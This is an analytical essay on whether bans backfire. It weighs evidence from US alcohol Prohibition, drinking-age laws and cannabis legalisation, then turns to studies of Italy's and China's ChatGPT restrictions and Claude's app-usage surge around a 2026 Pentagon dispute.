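People who argue that bans backfire often cite American Prohibition, which many believe made Americans drink more. From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution outlawed the production, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. The federal ban left people free to own and drink alcohol, though some states and cities had stricter rules (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*).

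### Estimating consumption when sales are illegal

Bootleggers kept no public sales records, so economists have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition. They rely mainly on deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), deaths that doctors attributed to alcoholism, and arrests for drunkenness.

Alcohol causes most cirrhosis. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared 16 countries and found that those with higher average alcohol consumption generally had more cirrhosis deaths, with a correlation of 0.75. But cirrhosis can take years to kill, while deaths may fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers. If drinking dropped in 1920 and then gradually rose again, cirrhosis deaths might reflect the drop at once but the rise only much later. Cirrhosis deaths also reveal little about light drinking, since someone who took up two cocktails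 a week at a speakeasy would probably never appear in the figures.

The count of deaths from alcoholism responds faster, but it depends on what doctors wrote on death certificates, and badly made liquor could raise it even while people drank less.

Arrests for drunkenness also respond quickly to changes in drinking. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Dills, Jacobson and Miron, 2005) uses two sets of city arrest figures, one collected by a group that supported Prohibition and the other by a group that opposed it. Before 1920, both tracked alcohol consumption closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.95. But arrests also depend on how police enforce the law. Drunkenness arrests would understate drinking if officers ignored drunks to make Prohibition look successful or recorded them as violating the new law instead, and would overstate it if officers became stricter.

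### Did Americans drink more?

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* puts average consumption in 1900–1915 at about 13 standard drinks a week per adult. From that level, the average adult's drinking would have fallen to about four drinks a week, then risen to eight or nine. This rise may be one source of the popular belief that the ban increased drinking, but on these estimates consumption stayed well below its old level. Even the economist Mark Thornton, in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), accepted with qualifications that the quantity consumed seemed to have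 fallen.

It is harder to say how much of the fall Prohibition caused. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 a year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron found that the rate had begun to fall in 1908, fell faster from around 1916, and was almost down to its 1920 low by 1919. Some of the steepest falls came in states that had never passed their own bans on alcohol, such as New York.

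Cirrhosis rates also change slowly. In Dills and Miron's model, about 0.87 of any change in the rate carries over to the next year. A drop in 1919 would therefore still leave

$$0.87^5 \approx 0.50$$

or half its effect five years later, with no help from Prohibition. Once they allowed for this and for other influences, they estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by 10–20%. Their average estimate was 12.6%, but individual versions of the model ranged from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase.

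The answer also depends on which date is counted as the start of Prohibition. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and banned sales of alcohol for drinking from July 1919. Including these wartime measures could make Prohibition's estimated effect much larger. Dills and Miron can't rule out that the measures explain much of the earlier decline in cirrhosis deaths, but they doubt it, because Congress provided no money for enforcement and because the war, the 1918 influenza epidemic and falling immigration may also have contributed.

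The arrest figures have the same problem. Dills and colleagues estimated that Prohibition cut arrests by roughly 20–30% in 1920–1922 and had almost no effect in 1923–1925. Yet from 1923 actual arrests were still 36–52% below their pre-1918 average. In their model, the remaining gap comes from other factors, such as alcohol taxes, the age of the population and each city's existing trend.

García-Jimeno (2016), in *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"*, estimated a much longer-lasting effect. In his larger sample of cities, arrests were still lower by about 8 per 1,000 people ten years after a city went dry, against a pre-1920 average of about 19 per 1,000. No American city was legally wet after January 1920, so neither study could compare the later years with unaffected cities. Their long-run estimates therefore depend heavily on each model's assumptions about what would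 have happened without prohibition.

State bans before 1920 should allow a better test, because wet and dry states existed side by side, but economists disagree about their effects too. Dills and Marion found that state bans had little effect on cirrhosis, perhaps because many were weak. Virginia, for example, let most men import a quart of spirits every 30 days. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that bans introduced between 1900 and 1920 significantly reduced deaths. Their study counted deaths from poor decisions as well as from alcohol-related disease, so it could have picked up harm that doesn't show up as cirrhosis.

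Law and Marks also measured more carefully who was living under a ban, allowing for delays in enforcement and for counties that were already dry. Suppose that 60% of a state's people already live in dry counties when the whole state goes dry, and that a ban cuts alcohol-related deaths by 10% wherever it is new. Deaths across the state then fall by only about 4%, and treating everyone as newly dry would put the ban's effect at about 4% instead of 10%. The correction makes sense, but the county records may be poor. Jacks and colleagues closely checked a small number of states in the standard data and found about 75% of the entries wrong. The size of the effect is therefore still uncertain.

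### Forbidden fruit or scarce supply

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He offered three possible explanations: demand for alcohol was insensitive to price, the ban made alcohol more attractive (a forbidden-fruit effect), or the ban failed to raise prices much. He found some support in existing data for the explanation based on prices.

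García-Jimeno tested the forbidden-fruit explanation more directly. When a city is already dry and a neighbouring state goes dry too, alcohol becomes harder to get in the city but no more forbidden. If scarcity reduces drinking, arrests in the city should fall further. He found that they did in data on 236 cities from 1911 to 1919. When the dry share of a state's border rose by 29 percentage points, arrests in its dry cities fell by about 1.9 per 1,000, a tenth of the average. He concluded that reduced supply, rather than a change in tastes, caused the sharp drop in arrests under Prohibition. But the effect nearly vanishes in his smaller sample of 66 cities. The test also shows only that supply mattered, so the ban could still have made alcohol more attractive to some people.

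Some people probably started drinking during Prohibition who would not have otherwise. Jacks and colleagues cite histories in which more women drank as drinking moved from saloons, where most customers were men, to homes, clubs and speakeasies. Mixed company may have attracted these women more than the ban did.

If the ban had made alcohol much more attractive, drinking should have dropped when it ended. According to Miron and Zwiebel, consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. This is consistent with Prohibition having only a small net effect on drinking by 1933, although habits may have been slow to change. Jacks and colleagues report that apparent consumption in 1934 was 37% of its 1910 peak and did not exceed that peak until the 1970s. The Great Depression explains some of the low figure in 1934, but cigarette consumption, which no federal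 ban restricted, fell by only about 15% between 1929 and 1933.

### The drinking age

A minimum drinking age provides the closest test of defiance in the alcohol research, because 20-year-olds and 21-year-olds are much alike except in what the law allows them. National Prohibition offers no such comparison, since it left no similar group of Americans who could still buy alcohol legally.

In 1987–88, soon after every US state had adopted 21 as the minimum age for buying alcohol, two researchers predicted that the law would arouse reactance and so lead more under-age students to drink. Engs and Hanson (1988), in *Testing Reactance Theory with a Nationwide Sample of College Students*, surveyed 3,375 students at 56 universities and found this:

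| | Under 21 | 21 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Drank at least once a year | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| Drank heavily (six or more drinks at a sitting, at least weekly) | 24.0% | 15.3% |

They published the result in 1989 as support for reactance theory, and it became a common citation for the claim that drinking ages backfire. But students under 21 differ from older students in other ways, such as being more likely to be new to living away from home and less likely to have a spouse or a full-time job. A single survey cannot separate these differences from the effect of the law.

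Comparing students' drinking before and after the law changed is a better check. Engs and Hanson had surveyed the same 56 institutions in 1982–83 and 1984–85 and found few changes in drinking that they could attribute to the higher age limit. This undermines their own interpretation of the gap between younger and older students. A later web survey at one university, *A comparison of the responsible drinking dimensions among underage and legal drinkers*, found that underage and legal-age drinkers did not differ significantly in how much they drank on their last social occasion or how often they binged. It included only students who drank, so it could not show whether the law led more students to start.

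*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) compared people just under 21 with people just over it. At 21, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and deaths rose by 9%, with deaths in motor accidents up 14% and suicides up 15%. Most influences on drinking change gradually with age, so the sudden jump is probably due to the law. If defiance were the main influence, drinking should fall at 21, when alcohol stops being forbidden.

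Under-age drinkers might hide their drinking from interviewers, which would exaggerate the jump. Blood tests avoid that problem. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* used toxicology results from drivers aged 16 to 25 who had died in crashes, and also found a sharp change in alcohol use at 21.

These comparisons cannot show how people react when a limit is new. A 20-year-old has lived with the age limit for years and will soon outgrow it, so she may have little reason to feel defiant. Studies of changes in the law are more useful here, such as those of Spanish regions, which raised their drinking age from 16 to 18 at different times. *Minimum legal drinking age and educational outcomes* (Bagues and Villa, 2025) uses the different dates to estimate that drinking among 14- to 17-year-olds fell by 7–17%. The regions often restricted advertising and entry to venues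 at the same time, so the age limit may not explain the whole drop. IZA World of Labor's *Academic benefits of reducing teenage alcohol consumption* adds that the reforms made 15- and 16-year-olds 18% less likely to get drunk, even though some still got alcohol through older friends.

Early access also seems to influence later habits. *Long-Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws on Adult Alcohol Use* (Kaestner and Yarnoff, 2011) compares adults who could drink legally throughout ages 18 to 20 with adults who could not drink legally at any point in those years. Men with early legal access drank 20–30% more than men without it, while there was no meaningful difference among women. If the higher drinking age had made alcohol more desirable for life, the men who grew up under it should have drunk more.

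More than 100 college presidents and other officials made a narrower argument in the Amethyst Initiative, which called for a review of the US drinking age. Its central claim, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011), was that the limit makes young people drink more dangerously. A limit could do this while reducing the number of drinkers, for instance by moving those who still drink from supervised bars to private parties. There is some evidence of such a move. The review *Examining the Intended and Unintended Impacts of Raising a Minimum Legal Drinking Age* describes a Dutch study in which 16- and 17-year-olds drank out of sight on private property more often after the age limit rose.

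But the most dangerous drinking does not seem to increase overall. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* that Canada's age limit substantially reduced "extreme" drinking and the death rate among young men. Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011) summarises Carpenter and Dobkin's estimate that lowering the age to 18 in the United States would cause about 8 more deaths a year for every 100,000 people in the affected age group.

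The limit works even though the police often fail to enforce it. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking*, another review, suggests that the law helped establish a norm against teenage drinking, which many young people follow because they think it is right.

### Cannabis

Cannabis allows the opposite test, because several governments have relaxed their bans on it. If prohibition had made cannabis much more attractive, use should have fallen afterwards.

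The Netherlands stopped enforcing its law against possessing small amounts of cannabis in 1976. In *Interpreting Dutch Cannabis Policy* (1997), Robert MacCoun and the economist Peter Reuter found little change in use over the following years. As coffee shops that openly sold cannabis later spread, the share of 18- to 20-year-olds who had ever tried it rose from 15% in 1984 to 44% in 1996. MacCoun and Reuter linked the rise to commercial promotion, though cannabis use also increased in some other countries during the 1990s. Any forbidden-fruit effect was evidently too small for relaxing the law to clearly reduce use or prevent the later rise.

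American states began to legalise recreational cannabis for adults in 2012. *Association of Marijuana Laws With Teen Marijuana Use* (Anderson, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) analysed surveys of high-school students up to 2017 and found that the odds of a student using cannabis were 8% lower after legalisation. A forbidden-fruit effect could explain the drop, but a simpler explanation is that licensed shops, which check customers' ages, may have replaced street dealers, who do not. *Recreational Marijuana Laws and Teen Marijuana Use* (Anderson, Sabia and colleagues, 2024) extended the data to 2021 and found little evidence of any association between legalisation and teenage use.

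The American test is also indirect, because legalisation applied only to adults and cannabis remained forbidden to the teenagers in these surveys. Legalisation may have made it less attractive to them as a symbol of rebellion but more attractive as a privilege of adulthood.

### Stronger and less safe products

Prohibition may reduce total use while shifting the remaining use towards stronger or more dangerous products. Thornton called the tendency towards stronger products the "Iron Law of Prohibition". The costs of smuggling alone can cause this shift, even if nobody is acting out of defiance.

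A smuggler who hides bottles in a truck takes up as much space, and runs about as much risk, with a litre of beer as with a litre of whisky. Suppose that smuggling adds $10 to the price of a litre of either drink:

| | Beer (5% alcohol) | Whisky (40% alcohol) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal price per litre | $1 | $10 |
| Legal price per 100 ml of pure alcohol | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Smuggled price per litre | $11 | $20 |
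| Smuggled price per 100 ml of pure alcohol | $22 | $5 |

When alcohol was legal, beer was a cheaper way to buy it than whisky. Under the ban, the same amount of alcohol costs more than four times as much in beer as in whisky, so drinkers have a reason to switch to spirits even if every drink has become more expensive. Suppose total alcohol consumption falls from 100 units to 60, while the share drunk as spirits rises from 40% to 75%. Consumption of spirits then rises from 40 units to 45, even though people drink less alcohol overall.

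Beletsky and Davis (2017) apply this reasoning to opioids in *Today's Fentanyl Crisis*. They argue that restrictions on prescription painkillers pushed some users towards heroin, and that pressure on the heroin supply favoured fentanyl, which is so potent that traffickers can hide many doses in a small package.

However, the theory depends on costs rising with the volume smuggled. If penalties rose with the amount of pure alcohol instead, or if people brewed beer at home, strong drinks would have less of an advantage. Buyers also care about more than strength, and many like beer for its taste. Heroin had been banned for most of a century before fentanyl spread widely in the United States, so prohibition alone cannot explain the timing. Products can also become stronger in legal markets. In Washington State, concentrated cannabis extracts for inhalation grew to about a fifth of legal sales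 within roughly two years of the first shops opening.

The evidence is clearer that Prohibition made alcohol less safe. Jacks and colleagues describe how bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol for drinking and how, to deter this, the federal government required manufacturers in the mid-1920s to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. To get a firmer figure, Jacks and colleagues compared cities that allowed alcohol sales after 1933 with cities that remained dry. Repeal reduced deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisonings, by 11.6%, or about 3,300 urban deaths a year.

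### How far the comparison with AI goes

Practically every American adult was familiar with alcohol in 1920, so Prohibition may be a reasonable guide to whether a government ban on a popular chatbot would raise or lower its use. It provides little evidence about banning an obscure AI model that people might first hear of through the ban.

AI models also differ from alcohol in how people obtain them. Bootleggers had to make or smuggle every bottle, so they faced new costs and risks with each sale. Anyone can copy the files of an open-weight model almost for free, and a copy doesn't run out. A ban on such a model may therefore create less scarcity than Prohibition did, although running a large model still requires expensive chips. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can shut it down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Officials could not have cut off the whole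 supply of alcohol that quickly. A ban on this kind of model could stop almost all use of it, so the partial recovery of drinking in the 1920s is no reason to expect its use to recover.

The smuggling argument for stronger products doesn't carry over well, because a more capable model is not necessarily harder to hide. The safety argument carries over better, because people who lose a chatbot with safeguards may turn to an open-weight model without them, much as some drinkers turned from legal whisky to redistilled industrial alcohol.

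Addiction is another difference between alcohol and chatbots. Cirrhosis figures mostly reflect heavy drinkers, many of them dependent on alcohol, and Dills and Miron cite evidence that heavy drinkers hardly respond to price. Chatbots do not cause physical withdrawal, so obstacles might deter their heaviest users more easily. But people who earn a living with chatbots have a financial reason to continue that most drinkers never had.

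Alcohol also harms people who never chose to drink it. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, estimated that repeal raised infant mortality by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them. They attributed up to 26,960 infant deaths through 1939 to repeal. Although repeal seems to have made alcohol safer for drinkers, Jacks and colleagues judge that repeal's immediate effect on public health was probably negative overall because of the harm to infants.

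Restrictions on AI could involve a similar conflict, since a ban might push some users towards less safe tools while still protecting other people from misuse. But a few determined attackers could cause most of the harm from a dangerous AI system, so halving the number of its users might prevent much less harm than halving the number of drinkers would.

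## Statistical studies of national restrictions on ChatGPT

Researchers have looked for the effects of national restrictions on ChatGPT in programmers' code and the abstracts of scientific papers. None of them had OpenAI's records of who used the chatbot, so they had to infer use from the traces it left. This early evidence covers November 2022 to March 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the versions of ChatGPT in use then.

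### Italy's four-week block

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. They used difference in differences to compare the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it.

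They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% on those two working days and then recovered. They measured output narrowly, as the chance that a person published at least one release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, that chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users were in this group, so the 50% fall amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release each day. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine-tenths. Neither total activity on GitHub nor broader measures of output fell detectably. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

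Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that Italians published less because they were busy looking for ways around the ban. The timing fits this explanation, since searches for VPNs rose most on the first working day and the increase faded over the next three. It would fit equally well if Italians had published less because they had to work without ChatGPT for two days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and extended the window to four working days on each side of the ban. Instead of releases, it mainly measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as adding code or proposing a change.

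With these changes, the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Experienced developers, who had opened their accounts before 2017, showed no systematic change in overall output, though they seem to have resolved fewer reported bugs and other issues. Less experienced developers became about 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of these developers' proposed changes. Only the increase in accepted changes remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky explain the gains by arguing that ChatGPT had given novices faulty code that took a long time to correct, though they also consider the possibility that it just distracted them.

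*Beyond Code* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. It covered 88,022 developers for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four afterwards. These are the three sets of results:

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | *Beyond Code*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | Two working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
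| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of code contributions a week |
| All developers | −50% (only those with an organisation) | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Developers with newer accounts | No significant change | About +8% | −15.2% |

*Beyond Code* attributes the disagreement to the short window in the 2024 paper, because programming moves in cycles of design, testing and feedback that last longer than four days. That can't be the whole explanation, because its own estimate for the first week of the ban alone is a fall of about 8%. The measures also differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main analysis treats a day with one contribution the same as a day with twenty, but they found a similar pattern when they counted contributions. The studies also define novices differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. It is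 not clear which result is right.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think novices did better because they lost a misleading tool, while *Beyond Code* concludes that they did worse because they lost a helpful one. Although they disagree, both explanations require that the ban took ChatGPT away from a fair number of people, and neither would make sense if it had raised use among programmers. This evidence that the ban lowered use is indirect and concerns only people who write public code, but none of it suggests that the ban backfired.

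There is also little sign that developers switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy, but *Beyond Code* dates their European launches later, to July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available. If many developers had switched to it, the ban should have reduced contributions less in programming languages that Copilot supported. Contributions fell by 5.2% in projects that used only those languages and by 8.5% in projects that used only others. The difference is consistent with some switching, but it is well within the margin of error.

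A ban like Italy's would interrupt much more work today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

### Why evasion shows persistence

Existing users needed a way around the ban to keep using ChatGPT, so the rise in VPN searches and Tor connections during the ban does not mean that Italians had become keener on it.

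Suppose that 1,000 people in a town use a chatbot when the government blocks it. Of these, 600 get an evasion tool and 400 stop using the chatbot, while 50 newcomers, intrigued by the news, get a tool and try it. Use of the chatbot falls from 1,000 people to 650, but use of evasion tools rises by 650, which on its own would make the ban look like a disaster. That rise is a very poor guide to how many people the ban attracted, because it would have been 600 even without the newcomers. Similarly, when China blocked Instagram, use of evasion tools surged while the number of people posting fell by nearly half.

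The Italian data cannot separate the 600 from the 50. They also cannot show how many people who searched for a VPN went on to use one, because Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use. In the 2024 paper they call their evidence of evasion "tentative". They add that many organisations forbid evasion tools on their devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly at home. To address the problem, *Beyond Code* looks only at the first week of the ban, on the assumption that few developers would have started using VPNs by then. But this check is weak because VPN searches jumped that same week.

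Figures from companies that sell VPNs need even more caution, because those companies have an interest in the subject. A reported 400% rise in sales after a ban could mean an increase from 100 a day to 500 in a country of 59 million people. One company's sales may also rise because it advertised heavily that week. Counts of restrictions may tend to over-represent bans that made news. Surfshark, for example, compiled its survey of chatbot restrictions partly by going through the top ten pages of search results for each year. Bans that made news are also the most likely to have an attention effect, so a list compiled this way would be a biased sample for estimating how often bans raise use.

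### ChatGPT in scientific abstracts

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, whereas Italy's government interrupted a service that people already had. TIME reported in 2023 that the company did not accept Chinese or Hong Kong phone numbers for sign-up, and that people in China were finding ways to use the chatbot anyway. ChatGPT was also unavailable in Russia and Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, set out to measure how much scientists in such countries used it. They analyzed preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them. About 234,000 came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and a random sample of about 106,000 came from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing.

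Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. Bao and colleagues used this pattern to build a classifier that detects abstracts edited by ChatGPT. They took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish each one. They then trained four standard algorithms to tell the originals from the polished versions by their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. For a new abstract, each algorithm estimated the probability that ChatGPT had edited it, and the classifier counted the abstract as edited if the average was above 50%.

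In tests on abstracts outside its training data, the classifier was correct about 97% of the time for biology and medicine and 94% for arXiv. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, depending on the server and the group of countries.

By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. The false alarms make this gap look smaller than it was in relative terms. Suppose that the program catches 95% of the abstracts that ChatGPT edited and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The true shares are then

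$$\frac{0.22-0.03}{0.95-0.03}\approx 21\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.11-0.03}{0.95-0.03}\approx 9\%$$

By these figures, ChatGPT helped write the abstracts of roughly one in five Chinese preprints, so the restrictions did not keep its use among these scientists low.

To compare the groups more fairly, Bao and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant:

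$$\text{use} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{no access}) + \beta_2(\text{subject}) + \beta_3(\text{month}) + \varepsilon$$

Here "use" is 1 if the classifier flagged the abstract and 0 if it didn't, and "no access" is 1 if every author was in a country without legal access. The number of interest is $\beta_1$, the difference in the rate of use between restricted and unrestricted countries among preprints from the same month and similar subjects. The last term, $\varepsilon$, stands for everything the equation leaves out. They estimated it for the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major public competitor, and for the full period to March 2024:

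| Difference in use, restricted minus unrestricted countries | First ten weeks | Full period |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| arXiv | −2.1 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language, all servers | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |

The journal version appeared in 2025. Its abstract, reproduced by Price (2025) in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, repeats the preprint's figures of ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of all preprints by August 2023 and use "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. The second figure must mean percentage points, because a 7.7% relative increase from 11% would give less than 12%. It is also close to the estimate for biology and medicine, and far above the one for arXiv. The conclusion about restrictions in science changed from "proven ineffective" in the preprint to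 the more careful "appear ineffective" in the journal.

The first ten weeks provide little evidence. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only about 3% of abstracts in those weeks, hardly more than its false alarm rate, so there was too little use to show a gap. On arXiv, the difference becomes significantly negative if preprints are classified by the country of their first author (−2.5 points) or last author (−2.9 points). Most of this early gap is probably measurement error rather than a sign that the restrictions worked at first, because the classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv abstracts from restricted countries before ChatGPT existed. The same error means that the later gap of 2.2 points on arXiv is, if anything, too small.

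### Did the prohibition raise use?

The rest of the preprint's title, "ChatGPT is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited", fairly describes the data. But there are better explanations for the higher use than the prohibition itself.

One possible explanation for the higher use of ChatGPT in restricted countries is that scientists there had more need for it. None of these countries has English as its main language, while the countries with access included the United States and Britain. Liu and Bu (2024), in *Towards the relationship between AIGC in manuscript writing and author profiles*, found that scientists from English-speaking countries were less likely to use AI tools for writing. Kalay, an economist at Macquarie University, found that measures of writing sophistication rose most among non-native speakers after ChatGPT's release. High demand could easily hide the effect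 of a restriction that works. Suppose that ChatGPT would have helped with 33% of Chinese abstracts with open access, and that the restrictions stopped a third of that use. The remaining 22% would still be twice the rate in countries with access.

To address this objection, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries, and they concluded that there was no evidence that open access would have raised it further. But the two main estimates, weighted by number of preprints, average about 6.8 points, so comparing countries with a roughly similar need for English removes about two-thirds of the difference. A better match might remove the rest, because scientists in Seoul and Shanghai may still differ in how well they write English, how strongly their universities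 reward publication, and which fields they work in. For biology and medicine, the regression distinguished only between computational subjects and all others.

A more basic problem is that more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries were Chinese, and nearly all the rest came from Russia and Iran. The study is therefore close to a comparison of China with everywhere else, and anything distinctive about Chinese science could produce the gap. The large number of preprints makes the estimated difference between the two groups of papers very precise, but the restriction varied by country, and three countries are a tiny sample for estimating its effect. In the study's favour, use in the other restricted countries was lower than in China but still higher than in countries with access. However, scientists in those countries, like those in China, write in a foreign language, so ordinary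 demand could still explain their higher use.

Some of the detected use may have been of other chatbots. China's first major chatbot, Ernie Bot, was open only to invited users from March 2023 and to the public from the end of August. Most of the rise to 22% came before the public release, so Ernie Bot can't explain much of it. But the 7.9-point gap is an average over a longer period, including seven months in which Chinese scientists had a legal alternative. If other models overuse some of the same words as ChatGPT, the classifier would have counted scientists who switched to a legal chatbot as circumventing the restrictions. Bao and colleagues consider other models unimportant, partly because ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Google searches for such systems from June 2023. But China blocks Google, so those searches are a poor guide to what people there were using.

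The sample also consists of people who are more likely than most to evade restrictions. Scientists who post papers in English on foreign websites have an unusually strong reason to want ChatGPT, and Bao and colleagues suggest that they may be better than other workers at getting around restrictions. Researchers with legal access may have used it more for other tasks, such as writing code, which can't be detected from an abstract. In that case the true gap in use could be smaller, or even reversed.

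A better test would follow countries whose status changed. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of Ukraine in February 2023, to Saudi Arabia that August, and to Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. Once access opened, use should have fallen relative to similar countries if prohibition had been raising it, or jumped if prohibition had been holding it down. There are probably too few preprints for this test, since these countries contributed almost none of the restricted group's papers, but there might be enough public code of the kind that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

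## Usage figures around individual AI bans and warnings

For most AI restrictions since Italy's block of ChatGPT, the evidence about use comes from companies that estimate app downloads, active users or card payments. Their figures rarely include a comparison group that wasn't subject to the restriction. But many of the figures are daily or weekly, so they can show whether a change in use began before the restriction that supposedly caused it.

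### Claude in February and March 2026

The federal order against Anthropic followed a month of public argument. In late January 2026, news organisations began reporting that the company was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk". The Pentagon made that label official on 5 March. A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as Liang reports.

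Few people lost access to Claude. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin was turning to other suppliers, but that Amodei said the label covered only work done directly for military contracts.

Claude's daily US downloads then rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days, according to Sensor Tower figures in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day the following week, and Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT led every day from then until the report appeared in June.

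But Claude had been climbing for weeks. These are its positions in Apple's US store, from Lee, from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, and from Market Realist:

| Date in 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|
| 28 January | 124th |
| Early February, before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements | 42nd |
| 22 February | Below 20th |
| 25 February | 6th |
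| 26 February | 4th |
| 28 February | 1st |

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude stayed in the top ten after the advertisements, which does not fit Lee's figure for 22 February. If Lee is right, Claude rose at least 15 places between that Sunday and the following Wednesday, while the dispute was escalating but before Trump's order. The ranks overstate the early climb, because the last few places are harder to gain than the first hundred.

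Estimates of active users are a better guide. TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that Claude had about 4 million daily users on phones at the start of the year, 5 million in early February and 11.3 million on 2 March. If the number had kept growing by a quarter each month, it would have reached about 6.25 million by early March, roughly 5 million below the actual estimate. The difference reflects the combined effect of everything new since early February, including the advertisements, the dispute and the order.

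Payment data suggest that much of the growth came before the order. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) reports an analysis of the card transactions of about 28 million American consumers. Growth in new subscribers was especially strong between the first reports of the dispute in late January and Amodei's statement on 26 February. Those subscribers could not have been defying the order, which came later, but they may have been reacting to the Pentagon's threats.

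*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly briefing from the app-analytics firm Apptopia, attributes Claude's success mainly to better products and advertising campaigns, though it accepts that downloads accelerated as the dispute intensified. Anthropic had released two popular work tools in January. According to Huang, its US advertising spending in the first quarter was also nearly 13 times that of a year earlier. These causes explain a steady climb well, but they don't easily explain why downloads doubled in two days. Anthropic did launch one well-timed feature that Friday, a tool for importing chat histories from rival chatbots, according to the American news site KQ2.

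Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday, while ChatGPT's rose by 14%. Google had no part in the dispute, and downloads of its chatbot Gemini rose by only 9%. General enthusiasm for chatbots therefore can't explain Claude's jump either.

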